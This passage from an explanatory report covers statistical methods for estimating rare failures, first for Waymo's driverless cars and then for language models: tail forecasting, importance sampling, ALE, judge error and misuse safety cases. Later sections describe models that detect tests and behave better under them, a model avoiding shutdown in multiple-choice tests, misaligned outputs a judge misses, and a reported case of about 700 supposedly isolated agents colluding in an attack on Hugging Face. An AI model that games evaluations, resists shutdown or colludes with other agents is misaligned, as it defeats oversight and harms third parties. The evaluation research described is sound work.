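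The record covers only surface streets, in places with hardly any snow. In November 2026, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, according to Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026). On 5 November, three of the cars had entered an active construction zone. The next day, on a freeway in San Francisco, one tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its cities. A passenger could not have learned about this danger from the surface-street record, however good it was.

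Waymo also combines the miles from all its software releases, which makes sense for measuring how its service has affected road safety so far. But whoever approves the next release needs to know how much of the old record still applies and what other evidence there is that the new software is safe.

### Conservative Bayesian inference step by step

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who thinks the RAND conclusion is correct if distance without an accident is the only evidence. Developers usually have other evidence too. For instance, a car may have a simple backup system that brings it to a safe stop, and engineers may be able to verify it by conventional methods.

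Bayesian statistics can combine such evidence with a road test, but it normally requires a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, report that it is hard to get even one or two points on this distribution from experts. People who assessed the software at Sizewell B seem to have used an informal rule instead. They were reasonably confident that its probability of failure on demand (pfd) was below 1 in 10,000, so they proposed to treat the more cautious figure of 1 in 1,000 as if it were certain.

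Conservative Bayesian inference makes this kind of caution precise. The assessor states a few beliefs and then uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the worst conclusion after the test results.

Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 1 in 100,000, but has no view on how high it might be otherwise. The system then handles 1,000 representative demands without failing. What is the highest chance of failure on the next demand that still fits these beliefs?

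It would be impossible to try every prior in turn, but mathematicians have proved that the worst one has a simple form. It puts the whole 80% on a pfd of exactly ε, here 1 in 100,000, which is the least favourable value the belief allows. It puts the whole 20% on a single worse value, q. After n demands without failure, Bayes' theorem gives a chance of failure on the next demand of

[0.8 × ε(1 − ε)^n + 0.2 × q(1 − q)^n] / [0.8 × (1 − ε)^n + 0.2 × (1 − q)^n]

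The remaining step is to find the q that makes this as large as possible. With 1,000 demands, some values of q give:

| Value of q | Chance that such a system survives the test | Resulting chance of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (it always fails) | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 1 in 99,000 |
| 1 in 900 | 33% | 1 in 10,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1 in 37,000 |

The worst value for the failure rate is about 1 in 900 demands. A system that fails much more often would almost certainly have failed during the test, and one that fails much less often does less harm. The assessor can therefore claim a chance of failure of about 1 in 10,000 on the next demand. Before the test, that chance was 1 in 5, because the worst case was that the doubtful 20% would always fail.

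After the first thousand demands, further testing brings smaller gains. Ten thousand failure-free demands would lower the figure to about 1 in 54,000. More testing could never lower it below 1 in 100,000, because the assessor gave no reason to believe the system was more reliable than that.

### Which targets become feasible

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to self-driving cars and extended it to tests in which some failures occur. In the main example, the developers aim for a car with a hundredth of the human death rate, and an assessor is 90% confident before the road test that they have succeeded. The car must then drive 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the RAND distance, before the assessor can be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver.

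The reason is easier to see when confidence is written as odds, where 90% is 9 to 1 and 95% is 19 to 1. In the worst case, the remaining 10% is the probability that the car is slightly more dangerous than a human driver. Such a car has a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, so passing a test of that length roughly doubles the odds that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, which is enough to reach 95%. If the assessor starts only 10% confident, the odds have to improve 171-fold, and the test has to cover 476 million miles.

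Most of the reduction in road testing therefore comes from the initial 90% confidence. An assessor who began with 95% confidence would need no road test. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the figure on how often similar verified systems have turned out to be free of dangerous faults, but they admit that finding support for such strong beliefs needs more research. Self-driving cars depend on machine learning, which engineers cannot yet verify as they can a simple shutdown system, so the argument for high initial confidence would have to rest mostly on the backup system.

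Less demanding targets take fewer miles to demonstrate. For a farm or factory vehicle in a restricted area, the developers might aim for one failure in 10,000 miles but need to show only that the rate is below one in 1,000. If the assessor is already 90% confident that they have met their aim, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough, compared with about 3,000 under the zero-failure rule.

A single death makes the road test far longer. To support a claim of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, the same assessor would need 3.9 billion miles. After 43 deaths, even a claim of 0.87, which is 20% better than human drivers, would take 79 billion miles. The distances are so long because the least favourable prior changes after a death and puts the 90% on an almost perfect car, with one death in 10¹⁵ miles. Such a car would almost never be in a fatal crash, so a death is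 strong evidence that the car belongs to the remaining 10%.

Zhao and colleagues chose 10¹⁵ miles to allow for rare mechanical failures, such as a tyre bursting at speed. The figure is too optimistic for a count that includes every death, because another driver can hit even a perfect self-driving car while it waits at a red light. Humanoid Liability, an online incident tracker, describes the San Francisco crash of January 2025 as this kind of collision. With a more realistic figure, one death would weaken the claim less.

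### Priors that only look cautious

In the example with 1,000 demands, the most optimistic assumption is that a system always fails if it is not as good as expected, although this seems cautious. A system that always fails would fail on the first demand, so a single success removes the assessor's doubt completely, and the final figure is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,600.

The worst prior for one question can also differ from the worst prior for another, so each question needs its own search. Suppose the assessor wants to know how confident to be, after the same 1,000 demands, that the pfd is at most 1 in 10,000. The least favourable prior for this question puts the doubtful 20% just above 1 in 10,000, where the test is least likely to expose it, and the confidence is 81%. An assessor who reuses the earlier prior, with the 20% at 1 in 900, gets an optimistic 92%. Zhao and colleagues show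 that the reverse mistake, using the worst prior for confidence to calculate the chance of failure, is also optimistic.

A uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally plausible, has a similar problem. With no deaths, it requires almost exactly the 275 million miles of the RAND calculation. But to support the claim of 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, it requires only 1.15 billion miles, less than a third of the distance under the conservative method. Although the prior looks neutral, its smooth curve contains detailed assumptions about rates for which the assessor has no evidence, and the data include too few failures to correct them.

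### A new version or a new city

Self-driving software changes constantly, and a strict assessor would start counting again after every update. Zhao and colleagues look for a middle course, in which the assessor states how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one. In their example, the old version has already driven the 69 million miles it needed, and the assessor wants the same 95% confidence in the new version:

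| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

With a doubt of 1%, the new version needs a test more than a quarter as long as the original. The last figure is more than twice the 69 million miles that the old version needed from the start. The test is longer, despite the extra evidence, because the assessor no longer has a separate 90% belief that the new version meets its developers' goal, and knows only that it is probably no worse than the old one. In the worst case covered by the remaining 20% doubt, the old version was nearly perfect and the update made it slightly more dangerous than a human driver. The old version's safe miles cannot rule this out, because a nearly perfect car would also have driven them safely.

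An extremely long record can make the problem worse. After enough miles without a death, the old version looks nearly perfect, and under the least favourable prior the new version is bad exactly when the old one is nearly perfect. The assessor would do better to find direct evidence about the update, for example by running the new version through every situation that caused trouble for the old one.

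The same calculation applies when a company takes an unchanged car to a new city. Confidence that the new roads are no more dangerous replaces confidence in the update. Waymo tests each software release separately before using it, and treats its crash record as a later check on whether those tests work.

### Tests that are not independent

All these calculations treat each mile or demand as an independent trial, but failures in one fleet can come in groups. The three Waymos that entered the construction zone in November ran the same company's software and met the same unusual road layout. A snowstorm or a power cut that disables the traffic lights could also affect hundreds of cars on the same day.

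Such links make a record without failures less informative. If the 1,000 demands in the earlier example came in groups of ten that always succeeded or failed together, the test would contain only 100 separate trials. The worst-case chance of failure on the next demand would then rise from 1 in 10,600 to about 1 in 1,200. Real links are weaker than this and harder to measure. Zhao and colleagues recognise that successive miles may not be independent, and plan to include this in later versions of the method.

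A company can reduce the problem by spreading its tests over many places, seasons and kinds of traffic. A million miles around one district may repeat the same few junctions thousands of times, so the later miles add very little evidence to the first thousand.

### Why falling disengagement rates are poor evidence

While a self-driving car has a human safety driver, the usual statistic is the number of disengagements, which are times when the driver takes over or the car hands back control. Disengagements are far more common than serious crashes, so a trend appears quickly. In an earlier paper, Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements and improved the forecasts by correcting for the models' past errors. They recommend such forecasts for planning tests, but warn against using them to decide whether a car is safe.

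Disengagement rates depend on the safety driver as well as the car. Drivers sometimes take over because the ride is uncomfortable or the traffic looks unfamiliar. They also miss dangerous mistakes that happen not to cause a crash. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more and watch less closely. If a car makes one dangerous mistake per 1,000 miles in two successive years, and its drivers catch 90% of them in the first year and 45% in the second, its disengagement rate halves even though the car is just as dangerous. A company can also lower its rate by telling drivers to intervene less.

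The other reason is that even a real trend averages over many updates, some of which may have made the car worse, while a safety decision concerns only the latest version. If that version has a serious new fault, the forecast will still reflect the earlier improvements until failures start to accumulate.

Zhao and colleagues see one legitimate use for such forecasts. If a model's predictions at 99% confidence had repeatedly proved right, it could supply the initial belief for a conservative calculation. Researchers would first have to remove unnecessary disengagements from the data and add dangerous mistakes that nobody noticed. They have also rarely tested these models at such high levels of confidence.

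### Making simulated traffic more dangerous

By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and over 10 billion in simulation. But realistic simulated traffic is as uneventful as real traffic, so most of those miles give little information about crashes. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, made the surrounding traffic more dangerous by using a neural network to decide when a simulated driver near the car should do something hazardous, such as cutting in too closely. They weighted each result, as in importance sampling, to correct for how rare the manoeuvre is in real traffic.

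Such a network is hard to train because nearly every moment of an ordinary drive is irrelevant to crashes. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They reported that this made testing between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster, which would reduce the 11 billion miles in the RAND calculation to between 110,000 and 11 million.

The researchers demonstrated the method by driving a real automated car among simulated vehicles on highway and urban test tracks. This tested the car's decisions and its physical response together, which a computer simulation alone cannot do. But because the other vehicles were simulated, the demonstration could not measure how often the car's sensors would miss a real one.

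The speed-up reduces the number of simulated miles needed, but it does not correct errors in the simulation. The weights come from a model of how often real drivers make each dangerous manoeuvre. If drivers cut in once in 100,000 miles but the model puts the rate at once in a million, the estimated number of crashes from cutting in will be ten times too low. A longer simulation will make this estimate more precise without correcting it. Comparing the accelerated result with an ordinary simulation will not reveal the mistake, because both use the same traffic model.

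Errors in the simulated sensors can matter even more. Suppose a simulation with perfect sensors gives one serious crash in 100 million miles, but real sensors miss an important object once in 10 million miles, and half of these misses end in a serious crash. The true rate is then six times the estimate, and five-sixths of the crashes are of a kind the simulation could never produce. The upper bound that Dietrich and colleagues derived for importance sampling does not account for these crashes, because it covers encounters that the sampling neglects, not those that the simulator gets wrong.

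Simulations of real crashes avoid some of the guesswork about traffic. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver at a time with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The first result is not very surprising, because the software does not speed and cannot be impaired by alcohol. The second is more informative, but crashes between human drivers cannot include the mistakes that only a self-driving car would make.

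Researchers can now test simulators more strictly by comparing their predictions with Waymo's road record for each type of crash. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars have had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. A simulator that predicted the same reduction for both would be wrong about how people drive around robotaxis, even if its total were right. This comparison is possible for injuries because there have been enough crashes to count. Fatal crashes are much rarer, so researchers would have to assume that a simulator that is right about injuries is also right about deaths.

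## Language models: estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

Waymo's cars took years to drive 271 million miles, but people send billions of queries a day to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Before release, a developer typically tests a model on hundreds or thousands of queries. If the model gives dangerous help once in a million queries, a test of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of finding no such failures, yet at a billion queries a day the model would fail about 1,000 times daily.

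If a model answers 1,000 queries without a failure, the zero-failure rule supports only a failure rate below about 1 in 220 at 99% confidence. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, give the example of a study in which a model trained not to scheme showed no "misgrading", one of the behaviours under test, in 2,800 trials. This supports a misgrading rate below about 1 in 600. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, warn that near-perfect benchmark scores can hide the difference between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability. A model with 99.9% reliability fails a hundred times as often as one with 99.999%, and demonstrating 99.999% by counting failures takes 460,000 queries without one.

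A failure can be rare because few queries provoke it, or because a query provokes it only occasionally. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same query may get 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests. When the models always chose the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. The researchers then collected 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request. Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

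### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this randomness to learn more from each test query. Most of them work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. For every query they measure an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if no answer in the test shows the behaviour, some queries have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the pattern among the highest may show how high the maximum would be in a much larger set of queries.

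They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reasons to expect that for the highest scores the logarithm of this share roughly follows a straight line:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, where a is negative.

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that only one query in n reaches has S = 1/n, so its forecast value is

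Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

and the corresponding elicitation probability is e^(−e^(−Q(n))).

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 and the tenth riskiest has 1 in a million. If the model answered each query once, the chance of seeing any failure would be below about 1 in 500. A line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.52, and every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by two-thirds. The forecasts are:

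| Number of queries | Forecast elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 |
| 1 billion | 45% |

A developer who planned to handle 100,000 such queries would therefore have a warning that at least one may elicit the behaviour quite often, although no query in the test did.

Queries that are each unlikely to cause a failure can together make one likely. If a million queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, by adding the extrapolated tail to the elicitation probabilities they measured in the test.

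### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Claude models, using queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, used up to 1,000 as the test, and forecast the risk of the riskiest query among another 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000.

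The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, were too low 72% of the time.

The average error of the new method was still 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have missed by more than a thousandfold on average. Most of these misses were probably on very small probabilities, since the average absolute errors were all below 0.02. The average error fell from about 2.0 powers of ten with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

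For speed, most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword. But a model can give the same dangerous information in many different ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

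They also tried the method on misaligned actions, such as a model avoiding being switched off. They varied the instructions that gave the model a role, such as medical or business assistant, and forecast the highest probability that it would choose the misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 0.05, but a model's choice between two written options may not reliably predict what it would do in a real situation.

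The largest simulated deployment had 500,000 queries. Jones and colleagues think the line could extend to billions of queries, but that would require extrapolating across six powers of ten from 1,000 queries, and their tests covered at most three. Small errors in the line grow the further it is extended. In the example above, suppose the riskiest test query had an elicitation probability ten times lower, 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, and the line still passed through it and the tenth riskiest. The forecast for 100,000 queries would fall fiftyfold, from 1 in 60 to 1 in 3,000.

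### Bent tails and missing groups

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analyse the sources of forecast error in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* and find that fitting a line to the ten highest scores typically produces forecasts that are somewhat too high, which is the safer direction. This may explain why only 34% of the forecasts in the chemical and biological tests were too low. Q(n) is the score that one query in n reaches on average, so even a perfect estimate of it would be below the actual maximum of n queries 63% of the time. Anyone who wants an upper limit for a safety case therefore has to add a margin.

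The tail also may not be straight. Schwarzer and Niekum measured several properties of real chatbot conversations, including toxicity, and found that the shape of the tail varied greatly with the property and the sample size. A good fit for one kind of failure is therefore weak evidence that the line will work for another.

The forecast can be much too low if the test misses a whole group of dangerous queries, just as a fault tree's estimate can be too low if it leaves out the flood. Suppose one query in 10,000 is in an obscure dialect, and the model's safety training hardly works in that dialect. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such queries, and the other queries may follow a perfectly straight line and give a forecast of 1 in 60. A deployment of 100,000 queries would include about ten in the dialect, each almost certain to cause a failure.

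Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that forecasts of its failures become more accurate. Their first version often did this by making the model worse, since a model that fails less often than forecast can close the gap by failing more. They then blocked any training step that would raise the risk on a task. In two small experiments, a game in which a language model must keep a password secret and a simulated robot that must avoid hazards, this reduced the forecast error without harming performance. But the researchers had planted the rare, dangerous groups of cases themselves. A developer who does not know that, for example, an obscure dialect causes failures may leave it out of the training too.

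### Making failures common in an altered model

Several methods published in 2026 address the other kind of rarity, where a given query produces a failure only occasionally. Researchers alter the model so that it fails much more often, study those failures, and use them to estimate how often the original model fails.

Angell and colleagues do this with importance sampling, which analysts also use for dangerous aircraft encounters. They sample answers from a version of the model altered to be less safe, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. They can limit extreme weights by blending the altered model with the original, much like the defensive mixture in the aircraft example.

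Angell and colleagues' estimates matched direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for failure probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. The direct counts used 10,000 answers per query, which is too few to check much smaller estimates. One estimate, 5 in a trillion, may be right, but nobody could confirm it by counting.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested importance sampling on much rarer events, down to 1 in a billion, whose probabilities they could establish independently. Their method doesn't need any initial examples of the failure. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million on a small model, estimates from 128 samples each were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95% of repeated runs, on average. The events were simple, such as whether certain words appear, and the two models were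 far smaller than those that companies now sell. The experiments therefore show that such small probabilities can be measured in principle, but they don't yet show this for complicated behaviour in a leading model.

All these methods need access to the model's internal workings or its exact word probabilities, so an outside assessor would depend on the developer's cooperation. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate one rare behaviour, extreme use of computing resources, without such access. The study covered twelve models, including two frontier models.

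### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Another way to estimate a rare failure rate is to extrapolate from models that fail more often. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blended a model with a less safe version of it in varying proportions. As the share of the safer model rose, the logarithm of the failure rate fell in roughly a straight line, which they extended to the safer model alone. The 30-fold saving in the title is for distinguishing requests the model would obey at least once in 100,000 tries from those it would never obey, which is easier than measuring a rate.

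Reichherzer and colleagues developed this idea into Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), which they published in October 2026. It starts from two versions of a model, one before and one after extra safety training. To amplify failures, ALE reverses the change that the training made and then exaggerates the reversal. To locate a good strength of amplification for measuring failures, it tries several and looks at how far the model's outputs shift. This step takes little work because nobody has to judge the outputs. The aim is a strength at which failures are common but their rate has not yet levelled off.

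ALE then takes about 1,000 outputs at that strength, and a judge labels each as a failure or not. The share of failures gives the rate there. The slope comes from the same outputs: for each failure, ALE calculates how quickly its probability rises with amplification, and the average over the failures is the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate. If P is the rate at the chosen strength, s the slope and d the distance back to the safety-trained model, the estimate is

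P × e^(−s × d)

Suppose 12% of the amplified outputs fail, each unit of amplification multiplies the failure rate by five, and the safety-trained model is 5.5 units away. Its estimated failure rate is then 0.12/5^5.5, or about 1 in 58,000. If the true multiplier over that distance were six, the rate would be about 1 in 160,000. The same error in the multiplier would change the estimate more over a longer distance.

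Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, that they had trained to write more secure code. One task was to write a program that compares two secret passwords without its running time revealing information about them. They used ALE to estimate 41 failure rates, each for one version of the model on one coding task. With 1,024 labelled outputs for each measurement, ALE came within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of the 41, at rates down to about 1 in 100,000. Measuring such low rates by direct testing can take hundreds of thousands of outputs.

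Each of the 41 targets had at least five directly counted failures, so that the estimates could be compared with something reliable. The test therefore covers only rates that a developer could have measured directly with enough effort, while the method would be mainly useful where direct measurement is impractical. Two of the four large misses were among the 29 targets with very short pieces of code, and two were among the 12 with complete functions. Large misses were more common on the more realistic tasks, at one in six, though 12 is a small sample.

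### Failures the altered model never produces

Importance sampling and trend extrapolation both rely on failures of the altered model, which may not be the kinds that matter in the original. A reader of Pernice and Aranguri's post gave the example of a model that calls its user a numbskull once in a million answers and a buffoon once in 100,000. If the altered model often says "numbskull" but almost never "buffoon", extrapolating its rate of insults back to the original gives about 1 in a million, when the true rate is 11 in a million.

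For complete functions, Reichherzer and colleagues could check how often this happened. They compared the programs that failed in direct tests of the original with those that failed under amplification. These are five of the 12 targets:

| Share of the original's failures that also appeared under amplification | Directly counted rate | ALE estimate ÷ direct count | Importance sampling estimate ÷ direct count |
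|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 8,300 | 1.3 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 1 in 12,500 | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 90% | 1 in 260 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| 94% | 1 in 11,000 | 1.9 | 0.80 |

Importance sampling can count only failures that appear in its samples. In the first row it missed the important ones, so its estimate was 77 times too low. In the second, a rare failure appeared once by chance with a very large weight, which made the estimate 11 times too high. The analysts who overlooked aircraft levelling off unexpectedly had the same problem. But when amplification reproduced the original's failures, importance sampling was usually more accurate.

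ALE did surprisingly well in the first two rows, considering that none of the original's failing programs had appeared. It relies on unseen failures becoming rarer at about the same pace as seen ones, which was roughly true in those two rows but not in the third, and is false in the insults example.

Reichherzer and colleagues recommend reporting the importance sampling estimate as a cross-check on ALE. A large gap between the two estimates is a useful warning. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both use the same outputs and can miss the same failures, as they did in the third row. The first column would show whether the estimates are accurate, but calculating it requires the direct test that these methods are meant to avoid.

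### From an estimate to a claim

ALE's record gives an assessor some basis for the confidence that the bound of Bishop and colleagues requires. Suppose ALE estimates a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 for one query, and the assessor is 90% confident, in line with 37 successes out of 41, that the true rate is at most three times higher. A direct test of 9,200 outputs without a failure provides a fallback of 1 in 2,000. If the fallback is certain, the chance of failure on the next output is at most

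0.9 × 3/100,000 + 0.1 × 1/2,000, or about 1 in 13,000.

This bound is more than six times better than the one from the direct test alone, but nearly eight times worse than ALE's estimate. The 90% confidence is also uncertain, because even if the 41 targets were independent and typical of future ones, the true share of large misses could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. Using 80% confidence instead of 90% raises the bound to about 1 in 8,000.

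Comparisons are less demanding. If a developer only wants to know whether safety training reduced a certain failure, ALE can estimate the rates before and after training from the same outputs, so some errors affect both estimates. Jones and colleagues tested a different comparison, forecasting which of two models would find the more dangerous query on a fixed budget. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer. Their accuracy rose to 79% when the true results differed by more than a factor of 100.

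### Queries and users that differ from the test

A safety case covers everything people will ask, so the test queries have to match the operational profile. For language models, even a small change in wording can make an estimate far too low. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading prejudice, the chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

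Angell and colleagues therefore also estimated the risk for new queries, using 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst of the remaining 70%. The predictions were good, but the test was easy. They split the requests at random, so different wordings of the same request could end up in both groups, and the second group was only a little over twice as large as the first.

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, but acknowledge that people may use a new model for new purposes. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes one part of this assumption explicit by stating an assumed fraction of users who are trying to break the model's rules, then estimates how often violations occur in the whole population. If the assumed fraction is 1 in 1,000 but the real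 one is 1 in 100, and nearly all violations come from these users, the estimate will be about ten times too low.

The calculations treat queries as independent draws, but hostile users also learn from earlier attempts. Someone who gets a refusal can try again, and someone who succeeds can tell others how. A query that works once in 10,000 tries gives a 63% chance of success to anyone who sends it 10,000 times. Attackers deliberately search for the inputs a language model handles worst, which nobody does to an aircraft's software. A failure rate measured on ordinary queries, or on attacks written before release, can support a claim about accidental failures, but it cannot put a limit on what such a search will find. The developer would need a separate argument about attackers.

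### What the judge counts as a failure

Testers cannot read hundreds of thousands of answers, so another program, the judge, usually labels the failures. The estimated failure rate is then an estimate of how often the judge would flag an answer. If the true rate is 1 in a million and the judge wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000, the estimate will be about 100 times too high.

Repeated sampling makes false alarms more likely to matter. With the same judge, a perfectly safe model that answered each request 10,000 times would appear to fail at least once on 63% of requests. Some of the harmful answers that Angell and colleagues found may be false alarms. The agreement between their importance sampling and their direct counts cannot rule this out, because both methods used the same judge.

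Reichherzer and colleagues found an example in their own tests. One coding task was to write a function that reads a file without letting a malicious file run commands. For two of the targets, in the second and third rows of the table, every directly counted failure was a program that read the file safely but handled an error badly. The test marked these programs as security failures, although none had shown unsafe behaviour.

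People can correct false alarms with little effort by checking the few answers that a judge flags. Missed failures are harder to find because they are among all the answers the judge accepted. Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned model could produce harmful outputs that its judge does not recognise. In that case, the estimate would be too low however many outputs the testers sampled.

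### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave well because it detects that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a model detects 99% of test queries and never misbehaves on those, but never mistakes a real query for a test. Its failure rate in the test will then be a hundredth of its rate in use. Importance sampling and ALE do not correct this. Both aim to recover how the original model behaves on the test query, so even a perfect estimate will include any good behaviour that occurs because the query looks like a test.

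A model that can always tell a test from real use would cause the same problem for the forecasts of Jones and colleagues as the obscure dialect, but in a more serious form. A larger test would eventually include some queries in the dialect, but no test of any size would include a query that the model takes to be real. The highest scores could still form a perfectly straight line, so the developer couldn't detect the problem from the fit.

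Realistic queries make tests harder for a model to recognise. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, the AI company OpenAI estimates how often its models misbehave on prompts that resemble real use, but this simulation becomes less precise when the behaviour is rare enough. Jones and colleagues suggest also monitoring elicitation probabilities after release, when the queries come from users. A developer could then extend access gradually and stop if the highest probabilities rose too quickly. With this approach there is no test for the model to recognise, but it provides evidence only after release, which is too late for a failure that must not happen even once.

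### Long tasks and groups of agents

Nearly all these experiments used a single question and a short answer, but developers increasingly use language models as agents, which carry out long tasks by running programs and using other software. Angell and colleagues think their method could extend to conversations with several exchanges, but this would require a model of how the user responds at each step, and errors in that model would affect the result.

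Long outputs also make importance sampling less stable, because an output's weight is the product of the probability ratios for each of its tokens (words or pieces of words). If the altered model makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% less likely than the original does, the output's weight is about 23,000. A few such outputs can dominate the estimate, and Yang and colleagues design their method partly to limit this.

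Groups of agents raise the problem of common causes again. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1 in a million chance of starting something harmful. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 1 in 1,000, and the chance that two or more do is about 1 in 2 million. But if any agent that starts something harmful persuades all the others to join in, the chance that all 1,000 take part is about 1 in 1,000. Each agent is then about a thousand times more likely to do harm than it was when tested alone. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in a cybersecurity test that July, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

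A developer can test whole groups instead of single agents, but the evidence accumulates slowly. If the agents can influence one another, a run in which 1,200 of them behave well may count as little more than one trial. Showing with 99% confidence that fewer than 1 run in 1,000 goes wrong would take about 4,600 such runs, or 5.5 million agents.

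## Frontier AI: risk models built on expert estimates

Knowing exactly how often a language model gives dangerous help is not enough to predict how much harm would follow. That also depends on how many people want to cause harm, how long they keep trying, how well they would do without the model, and how much damage a success would do. For catastrophic harm, nobody has measured most of these quantities. Analysts therefore use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists, and feed the answers into models that resemble the nuclear industry's fault trees.

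### The misuse uplift model

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its AI assistant is safe enough to release. Tests have shown that the assistant could help novices cause some kind of large-scale harm. The developer therefore argues that safeguards, such as training the assistant to refuse and filtering its answers, keep the expected harm below a chosen threshold.

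To support this claim, the developer has to estimate the assistant's uplift. The word usually means the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from access to an AI system, but in this model it is the extra harm expected per year. The model compares the risk without the assistant, with the assistant unprotected, and with the assistant behind safeguards. In each case the risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

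where a is the number of attempts per year and D the expected damage from a success. The function f(t) describes how long people keep trying before they give up, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t, so the integral is the average chance that an attempt succeeds. Only p(t) differs between the three cases. The uplift is

U = R(with safeguards) − R(without the assistant)

Specialists estimate a, D, f(t) and the chance of success without the assistant. They estimate the chance of success with the unprotected assistant from tests of its abilities.

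The developer tests the safeguards with an experiment. Specialists write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get the assistant to answer them. The developer records how long each member spends getting around the safeguards and grades the answers from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected assistant's). Banning the red team's accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer instead adds time to a member's total for each ban the safeguards would have imposed. A separate team determines how much time to add by timing its attempts to get past the identity checks on new accounts.

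The model treats safeguards purely as a delay. If a novice makes Q requests a day, and getting round the safeguards for r requests takes a total time E(r), then

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

For example, if a novice has to spend 30 days getting round the safeguards to do 30 days of work with the assistant, their chance of success after 60 days is the same as it would be after 30 days with an unprotected assistant. The delay lowers the risk because many people give up before then.

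### An illustrative calculation

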